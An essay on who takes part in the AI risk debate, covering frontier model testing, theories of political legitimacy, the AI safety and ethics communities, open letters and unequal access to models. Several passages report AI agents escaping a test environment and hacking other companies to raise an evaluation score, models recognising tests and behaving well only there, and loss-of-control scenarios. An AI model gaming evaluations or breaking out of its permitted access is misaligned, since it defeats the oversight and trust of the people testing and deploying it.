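# Who takes part in the public debate about AI risk, and what that means for the legitimacy of policy

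## What is the debate about AI risk, and what makes policy legitimate?

The debate about AI risk is a public argument over the harms AI causes or might cause, how likely and serious they are, and what governments and companies should do about them. As early as 1960, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that machines might come to dominate people as they grew more capable (Wang, 2024, *Contesting AI Safety*). Lawmakers took up the subject after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, and in November 2023 governments met at Bletchley Park in England for a summit on AI safety. Some of the rules they have discussed since then are becoming law. Because laws also bind people who had no part in the debate, it matters who takes part and why everyone else should accept the result.

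### Frontier models and how people learn what they can do

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write an essay, write software or operate a computer, whereas a chess program can only play chess. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, explains that developers produce these abilities through training rather than writing them by hand. They train a network of simple processing units on very large amounts of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the connections between the units whenever the model makes a mistake. New abilities sometimes emerge that the developers did not predict. People therefore have to build a model before they can find out its capabilities, meaning what it can do in tests or in real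 use.

Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few companies do it. The best-known American ones are OpenAI (which makes the GPT models), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini) and Meta (Muse). Alibaba and DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France also build large general-purpose models. The pace of releases is hard for outsiders to follow. *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), an article in the Indian Hindi-language daily Amar Ujala, counts 44 major models from the four American companies in 2026 up to 18 November, twelve of them in the last six weeks of that period. Many of the 44 were cheaper, lighter models rather than frontier models. The lead also changes hands. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on an independent index that both companies cite, according to *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber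 Model*, in the trade outlet PYMNTS. "Frontier" is also a sales word. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) offers customers "our new frontier model for your hardest projects".

Much of what the public knows about such a model comes from its maker. When a company releases a major model, it usually publishes a system card, a long document on how the model performed in the company's tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has chapters on biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and the model's ability to speed up AI research. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, goes through the card section by section and quotes OpenAI's verdict that the model reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and its "High" threshold in the other two areas. OpenAI has access to its models that nobody else has, but it also sells them, so readers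 have some reason to want a second opinion.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) is decent evidence that outside testing can change an AI model before release. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, got access on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November. SecureBio tested several versions with different safeguards. One early version, with its outer filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help in evading biological screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused all along, so the change strengthened a second line of defence. The testing was also limited, because SecureBio had only eighteen days and the access that OpenAI chose to give. Other outside results reach the public through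 OpenAI's own *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which includes sections on tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, and by Apollo Research, a private testing group.

People also learn about AI by using it. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by the end of 2025. These users had learned things that were not in any system card, such as which simple tasks a model botches after doing a hard one well. But ordinary users often cannot see the capabilities that worry specialists most. PYMNTS reported that OpenAI limited its GPT-6 Cyber model, which found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, to approved security customers.

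Testers also face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evaluation gap", in which results from tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a model will be in the world. Some models can tell a test from real use, which makes good behaviour in a test harder to interpret. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this awareness than its predecessor, and Mowshowitz quotes the passage with some alarm.

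### The risks in dispute

AI risk here covers all the possible harms of AI, present and future. Bengio and colleagues' 2026 survey sorts those that arise at the frontier into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and each group includes both observed harms and forecasts. Criminals already use AI for scams, blackmail and faked intimate images, and state-associated attackers use it in hacking. A biological attack with AI help remains a forecast, though several developers added safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that a model would help a novice build a biological weapon. Among malfunctions, invented facts and faulty code are routine. Loss of control, in which AI systems escape human control with no clear way to regain it, is a forecast. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence stops in December 2025, judged that the systems of that time lacked the capabilities for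 it. Events have since moved some way in that direction. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic both reported incidents in which test versions of their models got into other organisations' platforms online. These failures fell short of a true loss of control because OpenAI could still pause training and cut its models off from the internet. Systemic risks come from wide use across society. There are early signs of weaker demand for junior workers in some exposed occupations, such as writing, while mass unemployment is a forecast on which economists disagree. A full list of risks would also include bias and invasions of privacy, which the 2026 survey leaves out because it covers only the frontier. Biased hiring software was harming people before chatbots became popular.

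The most extreme forecasts concern existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) distinguishes scenarios in which AI systems seize control suddenly from newer ones in which people gradually lose influence as AI takes over work, culture and government. He objects that the gradual scenarios include hardly any organised public opposition as societies slide towards disaster, although people have usually put up more resistance to disruptive technologies. This objection weakens the details of those scenarios more than the case that the danger is real, since opposition can fail. He also notes that prominent researchers' views range from very optimistic to very pessimistic.

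The parties to the AI risk debate do not agree on what it is about. Wang compares two American texts that both promise safe AI. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights treated discrimination as a safety problem, while California's bill SB 1047, two years later, dealt mainly with mass casualties and very large financial damage. A model could meet either standard and fail the other. This difference roughly matches the split between an AI safety community, concerned chiefly with catastrophe, and an AI ethics community, concerned chiefly with bias, surveillance and concentrated power. Wang asks anyone who offers safety "safety for whom?", which is a political question.

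### What makes a rule legitimate

Any serious rule on AI will frustrate somebody, such as a company that wanted to launch this month or a citizen who wanted a ban. Legitimacy can mean that these people go along with the rule anyway, or that they should, and philosophers distinguish the two. In the descriptive sense, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) traces to the sociologist Max Weber, a political order is legitimate if the people under it believe in it, whether out of tradition, faith in a leader or trust in the law. Polls can partly measure that belief. In the normative sense, a political order is legitimate only if there is a good justification for its power. An order can be legitimate in one sense and not the other, because people sometimes accept a rule they were misled about or reject one they have good reason to accept.

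The political theorist David Beetham took a position between the two. He held that power is legitimate when someone can justify it in terms of the beliefs of those subject to it. Approval in a poll would not be enough, and neither would an excellent argument from premises that hardly anyone shares. The philosopher John Rawls held that an institution could be unjust and still legitimate, and democracies depend on something like this whenever the losing side obeys a law it thinks is mistaken.

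In *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* (1998), the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf asks what could create a duty to obey a collective decision that goes against one's own preferences. He finds two answers in Abraham Lincoln's Gettysburg Address. A decision has input legitimacy, or "government by the people," when it comes from the real preferences of those it binds, so that in obeying it they obey themselves. It has output legitimacy, or "government for the people," when it serves the common interest, and people should obey it because government can solve problems that individuals, markets and voluntary cooperation cannot. Besides efficiency, output legitimacy covers what a government must not do, which is why Scharpf includes constitutional rights and independent courts under it.

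Input and output legitimacy can be at odds. Seeking agreement from everyone affected does well on input legitimacy, but it may block every effective solution when interests conflict. Majority rule gets more done, but Scharpf thinks it gives the minority a reason to obey only if the majority takes the minority's welfare into account. Some colleagues complained that he had distorted the democratic principle by treating results as equal in importance to participation. Looking back later, Scharpf moved further from their view and gave output priority, because he thought rulers are justified by solving problems that people cannot solve separately.

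Neither idea covers what happens between the public's demands and the finished policy. Vivien Schmidt, who studies the European Union, calls the quality of this middle stage "throughput legitimacy". In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, Schmidt (2010) judges it by whether officials work efficiently, whether others can hold them responsible, whether citizens can get information, and whether organised groups of citizens have access to the decision and influence over it. She hoped that better input, output and throughput could reinforce one another. Her 2013 article of the same title is more guarded about throughput. She argues that good results may make up for thin participation, and participation for mediocre results, but a fair procedure is unlikely to make the public forgive either failing. A corrupt or biased procedure, however, discredits the whole policy, no matter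 how popular or effective it is. Because this claim is about how the public reacts, it concerns descriptive legitimacy at least as much as normative legitimacy. Schmidt offers it as a suggestion drawn from the European Union, and although it is plausible for AI, she did not test it there.

### An invented rule

Suppose a country requires companies to submit every frontier model to a state laboratory before release, and lets the laboratory block any model that gives real help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

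In the first hypothetical case, a minister issues the rule by decree, on the advice of a dozen specialists. The laboratory finds a weak safeguard, much as SecureBio did, and the company repairs it. The output is good, but the input is poor because nobody asked the citizens, some of whom might have wanted the laboratory to look for discrimination in hiring as well. Given his later views, Scharpf could accept this more easily than his critics could.

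Suppose instead that an elected parliament passes the same text, after a campaign in which every party promised it. The democratic input could hardly be better. But the model detects the laboratory's tests, behaves well in them, and helps an attacker a month after release. The rule has failed to give voters the protection they wanted, and the certificate may have made some of them less careful.

The procedure can go wrong even when the voters want the rule and the tests work. For example, the laboratory might borrow its staff from the companies it examines and keep its results secret, and only company lawyers might see the drafts. If Schmidt is right, a newspaper report exposing this would hurt the rule more than years of open hearings had helped it.

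Legitimacy also depends on whose consent counts. Scharpf gave the example of the German central bank, whose interest rates could put French workers out of work although no French voter had a say in them. A testing rule in one large country could delay or alter a model that people use on every continent. Scharpf also worried that governments competing for mobile capital would adopt policies that favoured its owners, and a country that hopes to attract AI companies has a similar motive to keep its tests easy.

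### Taking part, knowing and having influence

Being "in" the AI debate can mean at least three things, though people often speak of it as one. Schmidt distinguishes participation, access to information and influence on a decision. Someone who marches, posts or answers a consultation participates, regardless of what they know or whether anyone listens. An engineer under a confidentiality agreement may know more about a model than any commentator but say nothing in public. A legislator with the deciding vote has influence even if she has never read a system card.

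The release of GPT-6.2 Astra shows that knowledge, participation in public debate and influence do not always go together among well-informed people. SecureBio's testers had knowledge and influence, since OpenAI changed a safeguard after hearing from them. Mowshowitz had knowledge and took part in public, but he published his commentary four days after the release, too late to affect it, though it may affect the next one. Millions of users knew something of what earlier models were like but had no part in the decision.

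Mowshowitz is an example of a close follower, someone who uses, tests or reads about frontier models often enough to notice each advance. A debate led by such people may be well informed but unrepresentative. If so, it could help governments write rules that work while leaving most of the people affected without a say. But the debate may be neither well informed nor unrepresentative, since long exposure to the models could distort a person's sense of danger as easily as sharpen it, and close followers may have much the same worries as everyone else.

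## Who takes part in the debate?

The specialists in the AI risk debate come mainly from five groups: the AI safety community, the AI ethics community, the leaders and staff of AI companies, academic scientists, and sceptics who think the others exaggerate the larger dangers. Many people belong to more than one group. Kasirzadeh, for example, lists posts at both Carnegie Mellon University and Google DeepMind, and co-wrote a study of the quarrel between safety and ethics researchers, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026).

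### The AI safety community

The AI safety community started outside the universities. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000 and wrote at length about machines that might improve themselves until nobody could stop them. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, many of today's prominent researchers say his essays and Harry Potter fan fiction helped draw them into the field. In 2003 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the field's best-known thought experiment, in which an AI makes paperclips at the expense of everything else, including people. The computer scientist Stuart Russell founded a research centre on AI safety at Berkeley in 2016, but most academics still considered the subject fringe. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models, compared their suspicion to the way people feel about someone "trying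 to recruit you to their religion".

Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) credits the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with turning this philosophy into a technical programme. One of its five problems was reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. Something similar happened at OpenAI in July 2026. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the company revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies to try to raise their score on a cybersecurity evaluation.

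The community's main claim is that advanced AI could escape human control and cause a catastrophe, so people should work out how to control such systems before anyone builds them. Members disagree about how likely this is. Yudkowsky argues that any superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) built with current methods will lead to human extinction, while Bostrom thinks the outcome could be either wonderful or disastrous. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 safety experts, describes a field more divided than outsiders may think. Members do not even agree on what the field covers. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine the simple definition that AI safety is any research meant to prevent or reduce harm from AI. By that definition, a study of biased hiring software would be safety research, but they argue that many safety researchers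 and organisations do not think or talk about their field this way.

The community working on AI risk is still small. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* estimates that a few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017, and over a thousand by 2025. 80,000 Hours gives career advice and encourages people to join the field, so it helped produce the growth it measures.

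Much of the money comes from donors with ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do as much good as possible with a given sum. The largest is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which Transformer reports has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the arrival of very powerful AI. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, though Transformer has published a long criticism of the community. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, a data analysis on the web forum LessWrong, government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023, when countries including Britain began setting up their own institutes. If that is right, the field no longer depends on one kind of donor, although government institutes may still hire people whom those donors trained.

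### Is the safety community too insular?

In *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (First Monday, 2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues argue that several overlapping groups have merged into one "epistemic community", meaning a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. The groups' interests include effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism, the view that people today should give great weight to the far future. The study examines how people's activities at four sites of community life keep the community going. It is qualitative, so it does not measure how many members hold each belief.

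Web forums and career advice draw people into the community. Ahmed and colleagues imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, finds the forums, and takes a job at a company building language models, where she still reads the forums in her spare time. Forecasts make the work feel urgent, for example by predicting that human-level AI is two years away. Research papers turn shared worries into technical problems, and prize competitions offer money for work on questions the community considers important. These activities reinforce one another, since a recruit may later write a forecast or paper that attracts the next recruit.

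The four sites show that a community exists, but they are weak evidence that something is wrong with it, since cardiologists also recruit students, publish papers and give each other prizes. The study also appeared in a special issue with a strong position of its own. Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* quotes the issue as arguing that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists constrain what can appear in computer science publications. On the podcast episode *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, the host sums up Ahmed's criticism more harshly than the study's abstract does, describing a community sustained by its own sense of urgency, much of which comes from American fear of China.

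Insularity would be harmful if it let bad ideas escape criticism, and Transformer has more direct evidence on this point. To join the AI Alignment Forum, where many researchers publish, a newcomer must win the trust of existing members, and a job in the field is not enough. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside academia why they did not publish in the usual machine learning venues, and one common answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model works internally, keep rediscovering published methods. Another group of researchers warns that studies of "scheming" AI could repeat the mistakes of scientists who, 50 years ago, saw too much language in the gestures of trained apes. They observe that a small,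 overlapping group of authors wrote most of the papers reporting such behaviour, and that these authors belong to a close-knit community which has argued that human-level or superhuman AI could arrive soon. They see this as a constant risk of groupthink.

Insiders defend these habits mainly on grounds of speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing group Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. Peer review in computer science is also in poor shape, with some overworked reviewers handing the job to ChatGPT. Authors often get a detailed reply on LessWrong much sooner than they would from a journal. These are good reasons to avoid journals, but authors who do so still need criticism from people who start from different assumptions.

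Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, rejects the charge more directly. He argues that the community has members in many countries and professions, including some who build AI and would lose money under strict regulation. But he defines the community very broadly, including people who "may not have explicitly labeled themselves" as members, such as the philosopher Luciano Floridi. A community that includes everyone who shares its doubts will naturally look diverse. His evidence shows that the worry has spread well beyond the core group. He offers less evidence about who trains the researchers, funds their projects and reads their drafts, the roles in which Transformer finds the same few people.

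The core group is largely as insular as its critics say, but that doesn't mean its main worry is wrong. The community's results are mostly free to read, and the comparison with ape research shows that outsiders can check them and object. The community has also suffered politically. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that a technical community raised the alarm before it had built a broad coalition that could turn people's fear into political action.

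### The AI ethics community

The AI ethics community grew up around failures that researchers could already document. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. The community's two main conferences, FAccT and AIES, also date from 2018. Roytburg and Miller trace its ideas to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science. An engineer in the safety community might see a harmful system as one with a badly specified goal, while an ethics researcher is more likely to ask who chose the goal and whether the people it affects could have refused. Ethics researchers therefore usually propose public participation and legal accountability as well as better software.

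Universities employ many of these researchers, and technology companies have employed others. Gebru helped lead an ethics team at Google until 2020, when she left in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. She then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute with money from charitable foundations, including Ford and MacArthur. Company jobs have been insecure for other researchers too. *AI safety on whose terms?*, a 2023 article in Science, notes that major companies were cutting the teams that dealt with harm from current systems while reportedly investing heavily in AI safety.

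The ethics community also has outsiders. *Epistemic Power, Objectivity and Gender in AI Ethics Labor* (2024) draws on 75 interviews with technologists, including developers, artists and activists, about what counts as legitimate ethics work. The paper reports that work that looked scholarly or produced numbers had won some acceptance, but work based on people's own experience of harm had not. A woman rejected by a hiring system may therefore struggle to be heard even by people who study such systems.

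Ethics researchers often complain that the safety community's talk of extinction draws money and attention away from people whom AI is harming now. The argument is weaker for money, because a donor who gives to prevent extinction might never have paid for an audit of hiring software. It is stronger for attention, which ministers and journalists find harder to divide. Safety researchers complain in turn that an engineer cannot tell from a demand for "justice" what to change in a model. In *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) treat the picture of two opposed camps as a caricature, and set out where the two really differ and where they are alike.

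### Companies, universities and sceptics

Some of the people who run AI companies came to the subject through the same fears as the safety community. Dario Amodei, lead author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, now runs Anthropic, and Transformer traces Sam Altman's decision to found OpenAI to the same body of writing. They usually argue that the technology could be catastrophic but that someone will build it anyway, so careful people should build it first. Transformer calls this "safety-washing". The argument is convenient for companies that depend on investment and sales, though it could still be true. One way to judge whether the leaders believe it is to see if they ever accept a setback to their business for the sake of safety. OpenAI paused training its models after the July break-in, according to Axios, and Altman said afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

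Their employees are less free to talk. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer about a large review process in which policy, communications and legal staff combed through research papers, mostly for how they would look. A former OpenAI researcher said that claims about how good AI would be faced a much lower bar than claims about its downsides. The journalist Jasmine Sun therefore relied on off-the-record interviews. Introducing a conversation with her, Qureshi says that many AI researchers expect mass job losses, and some see a chance that their technology will kill everyone, but they keep building it. Such interviews can show that these researchers exist but can't establish how many there are.

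Academic scientists laid the foundations of modern AI, including the main methods by which neural networks learn, and then lost the lead to companies with more money. According to Transformer, training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips. An average doctoral student in computer science is paid about a fifth as much as OpenAI's median technical employee. Academics have no common position on AI risk. They have more freedom to publish, but their funding is not always independent of the safety community, since Coefficient Giving also supports university researchers. Saphra and her co-author Sarah Wiegreffe joked that academics were taking up interpretability because there was free pizza, students needed advisers and funders needed someone to fund.

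The sceptics are the least organised of the five. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, both computer scientists at Princeton when they published *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), argue that AI will spread through society gradually, as electricity did, and that people will have time to keep it under control. Other sceptics belong to the ethics community. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite ethics papers objecting that fear of losing control assumes a competence that AI products often lack. That objection is less convincing for agents that broke into Hugging Face than it was for the chatbots of 2022. More capable AI does less to weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because it also concerns how fast institutions adopt the technology.

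Some people who share the safety movement's aims are also sceptical of it. In a discussion of *The AI people have been right a lot* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one contributor who had long doubted AI safety as a cause argued that no clear evidence showed the movement had changed the course of AI for the better. Films such as *The Terminator* had introduced the public to dangerous machines decades earlier. This is a fair challenge to the movement's claims of influence, but it doesn't address whether AI is dangerous.

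### How separate are safety and ethics researchers?

To measure the split between safety and ethics research, Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They searched the papers for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model remove irrelevant papers, which left 6,442. They counted papers that matched only safety keywords as pure safety, those that matched only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and the rest as mixed. They scored authors the same way, by adding up the matches across all their papers.

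Roytburg and Miller then drew a network in which two researchers have a tie if they have written a paper together, and calculated its homophily, the share of ties that join people in the same camp. Suppose Ada, Ben and Cho have all written with one another about safety, Dev and Eve have written together about ethics, and Cho and Dev have written one joint paper. Four of the five ties join people in the same camp, so homophily is 80%. In the real network it was 83.1%, a result the researchers describe as a schism.

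But Cho and Dev's joint paper probably used keywords from both lists, which would make them both mixed authors. Ada and Ben's tie would then be the only one left between two authors of the same pure type. Homophily drops to 20% if every other tie counts as crossing the divide, but rises to 100% if ties to mixed authors are excluded. The result depends almost entirely on how we treat ties to mixed authors. In the real network, which consists of the 4,564 authors with two or more papers, 51% are mixed.

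Roytburg and Miller do not explain how they treated the mixed authors, but their percentages give a strong clue. Safety researchers have 73.5% of their ties with other safety researchers, and ethics researchers have 68.2% of theirs with other ethics researchers. For every 100 ties between the two groups, that implies about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics. Ties within a group are then 491 of 591, or 83.1%, which matches the overall figure without counting any ties to a third group. Roytburg and Miller therefore seem either to have left out the mixed authors' ties or to have put each mixed author into one camp. Either way, the result does not support their statement that over four in five collaborations are between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics.

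The 51% also calls for caution, because the safety keywords include "testing" and "validation", and an ethics researcher could be counted as mixed for using one of these ordinary scientific words. But even if many of the mixed authors are mixed in name only, it would be strange for a schism to have half the regular authors appearing on both sides.

Roytburg and Miller's other main finding is that the two fields depend on a few go-betweens. They trace the shortest chain of co-authors from each safety researcher to each ethics researcher, and the best-connected 5% of authors appear in 88.1% of these chains. (The paper's abstract refers to 5% of papers, but the results concern authors.) When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the top 5% still appeared in 86.4% of the chains. Nearly all of the concentration therefore arises because some researchers have many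 co-authors, as in most sciences.

There is better evidence for a milder separation. Within five steps, 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher can reach each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels are assigned at random. But the figure for pairs of ethics researchers is only 15.0%, so part of the apparent gap between the fields comes from ethics researchers being loosely connected to each other. The study also leaves out preprints and forum posts, where much of the safety community publishes, and including them might show a wider gap.

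Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied what papers discuss rather than who wrote them. They gathered 3,555 safety and ethics papers and had a language model score how far each one engaged with the other field and combined the two fields' concerns. They checked the rarer classifications and a sample of the rest by hand. Their agreement with the model was only moderate at first and improved after they had read its reasons, so the exact numbers are somewhat uncertain. The model classed 95.4% of the papers as disengaged from the other field. Another 72 put the two fields' concerns side by side, 59 tried to connect them, and 32 attacked the other field. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to attack the other field, but the counts were small, at roughly 26 papers against 6.

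The result looks more like specialisation than hostility. There are many mixed authors, and a "disengaged" paper doesn't necessarily reflect a refusal to talk. A paper on one technical fault in a language model, for example, has no particular reason to discuss biased policing. The fields do overlap on value alignment, the attempt to make AI act on human values. Some of the connecting papers use a safety technique for training a model on human preferences to examine whose preferences should count. Some of the hostile papers argue that nobody can combine conflicting values into a single target.

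Specialisation can still distort policy. Roytburg and Miller point out that international reports on AI safety have included little about bias, while UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics does not cover long-term catastrophe. A government that consults only the safety community or only the ethics community is likely to hear about only some of the risks.

### Who signed the open letters

The groups' public positions are easiest to see in open letters. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risk, published the "pause letter", which asked AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signers included academic scientists such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, as well as Elon Musk, who started his own AI company that year. Roytburg and Miller count support for the pause as common ground between safety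 and ethics. But Gebru and three co-authors of her paper on language models responded on 31 March with a statement criticising the letter for focusing on imagined future dangers when companies were already doing harm.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence extinction statement. It held that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This time the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed, as did Bengio and his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and strong public support for it. Hinton and Bengio signed again, along with people from far outside the field, including Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist. The heads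 of the three companies did not sign this one.

Employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signers included senior executives. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, puts the number of signers at 1,224 a day after publication and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the letter. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) counted 1,324 a few days later, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

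Company leaders have been most willing to sign statements that demand the least of them. The extinction statement did not ask them to do anything in particular, whereas a ban on superintelligence would have ended the project that some of them are working on. "Pacing the Frontier" falls in between. According to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), the letter urges the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It leaves open when anyone should use those tools. CNN's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) nevertheless reported that the staff had urged the government to slow AI down, which some signers may want but the letter does not request.

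A signature shows that someone was willing to put their name to a particular text on a particular day. It is more significant when the signer works for a company that the proposal might restrain, but less so once the employer has endorsed the letter too. It does not show how likely the signer thinks a disaster is, or whether they will act differently at work. The 1,224 names also do not show what most employees believe, because people chose whether to sign. A survey of AI researchers at least tries to reach people who would never sign such a letter.

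A missing signature is even harder to interpret. Willison noticed that Anthropic had not signed another letter that July about open-weights models, which anyone can download and run. Three days later the company published its own position, in which it warned about misuse of powerful models and said that it had never advocated a ban on open-weights models. Before that, readers could easily have concluded from the missing signature that it wanted one.

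## Why is discussion concentrated among people who follow frontier AI closely?

People who follow frontier AI closely do much of the detailed arguing about AI risk. The people who signed "Pacing the Frontier" work at companies that build frontier models, and writers such as Mowshowitz and Willison, who critiqued the letter within days, follow those models closely too. There are several possible reasons. Other people may be unable to get the strongest models, or may never use them for the tasks they have become good at. Keeping up may take more time than most people have. Or people who already expected powerful AI may have chosen to follow it and then recruited others like themselves. More than one of these reasons could apply, but which is strongest affects what would widen the debate. Cheaper subscriptions would help if cost keeps people out, but would do little if most people aren't interested.

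### Who can use the strongest models

People are unlikely to be impressed or alarmed by a model they have never used. In July 2026, Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* described a "class divide" between Americans who use frontier models heavily and everyone else. It cited OpenAI figures showing that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users and more than 50 million paying subscribers, or about one subscriber for every 18 users.

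Axios' figure of one paying user in eighteen leaves out business accounts. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, OpenAI announced both numbers behind that figure in February, and the 50 million were all individual subscribers. Another 9 million or more people used paid business accounts, which brings the total to 59 million, or about one user in fifteen. On 2 December, OpenAI said that more than 100 million of its more than 1.2 billion weekly users were paying, as Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) reports. This is one in twelve, including business accounts. The paying share therefore rose over those ten months by less than a comparison with Axios' figure would suggest. Both counts leave out people who use ChatGPT for free but pay for Claude or Gemini.

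Far fewer people use coding agents, which can work on software for a long time with little supervision. OpenAI's agent, Codex, had more than 5 million weekly users in June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). That is about one for every 180 of ChatGPT's 900 million users. Including rival agents would raise the total, but probably not enough to make using a coding agent a common experience.

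Some models are not for sale to the public. Axios ranks free users lowest, followed by paying users, "power users", people with early previews, and finally insiders who test models that others can only read about. OpenAI first offered its Sol model to selected organisations. American export controls took Anthropic's Fable offline worldwide for nearly three weeks in June. Anthropic let only a few trusted organisations use Mythos, which is more powerful than Fable.

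Access does not seem to be the main obstacle, because people often did not use stronger models that they already had access to. Before August 2025, ChatGPT subscribers who wanted a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers, had to pick one from a menu. OpenAI then introduced a "router" that sent harder questions to such a model automatically. According to Sam Altman's figures, quoted in Willison (2025), only 7% of subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan used a reasoning model on a given day before the change, and 24% did afterwards. Among free users, the share rose from under 1% to 7%.

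The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* reports that OpenAI withdrew the router from free users and the cheapest paid plan after four months. Someone familiar with the decision said that daily use had fallen because reasoning models could take minutes to reply. These models were also expensive for OpenAI to run. Free users could still select a reasoning model manually, but few had done so before the router, when that was the only way to get one.

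Use varies widely even among people who pay the same price. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) reports how much text the company's models produced while reasoning for each Plus subscriber. A subscriber at the 95th percentile used seven times as much reasoning as the median subscriber, and the average OpenAI employee used fifteen times as much. Among active users of ChatGPT Enterprise, which employers pay for, 14% had never used reasoning. OpenAI sells these products, so it has an interest in describing light use as a gap to close, and people with easy questions don't need much reasoning. Still, the figures show that many people don't use a stronger model even when they already have access to it.

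Axios compares the divide with rural electrification in the United States, where nearly 90% of urban homes had electricity by 1930 but only about 10% of farms did. The farms had no power lines, so the comparison works for Mythos, which most people could not get. It works less well for the reasoning models, which ChatGPT users could choose from a menu they seldom opened.

### Progress that most people never see

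People have complained since at least 2023 that free chatbots give the wrong idea of AI. Ethan Mollick, a University of Pennsylvania professor who writes about AI in the workplace, made this complaint in a remark that Willison reposted. Almost everyone in Mollick's audiences raised a hand when he asked who had used the free version of ChatGPT, but almost no one did when he asked about GPT-4, then a paid model. He thought that because OpenAI was giving away the "bad" AI, most people were missing why a minority found the technology so important.

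Mollick's argument implies that the gap should shrink when free users get a better model. By December 2025 they had a better default model, GPT-5.2 Instant, which came well after GPT-4. Yet in April 2026 Andrej Karpathy, who had worked at OpenAI and led AI at Tesla, wrote on X that there was "a growing gap in understanding of AI capability" (quoted in Axios' *The three realities of AI*).

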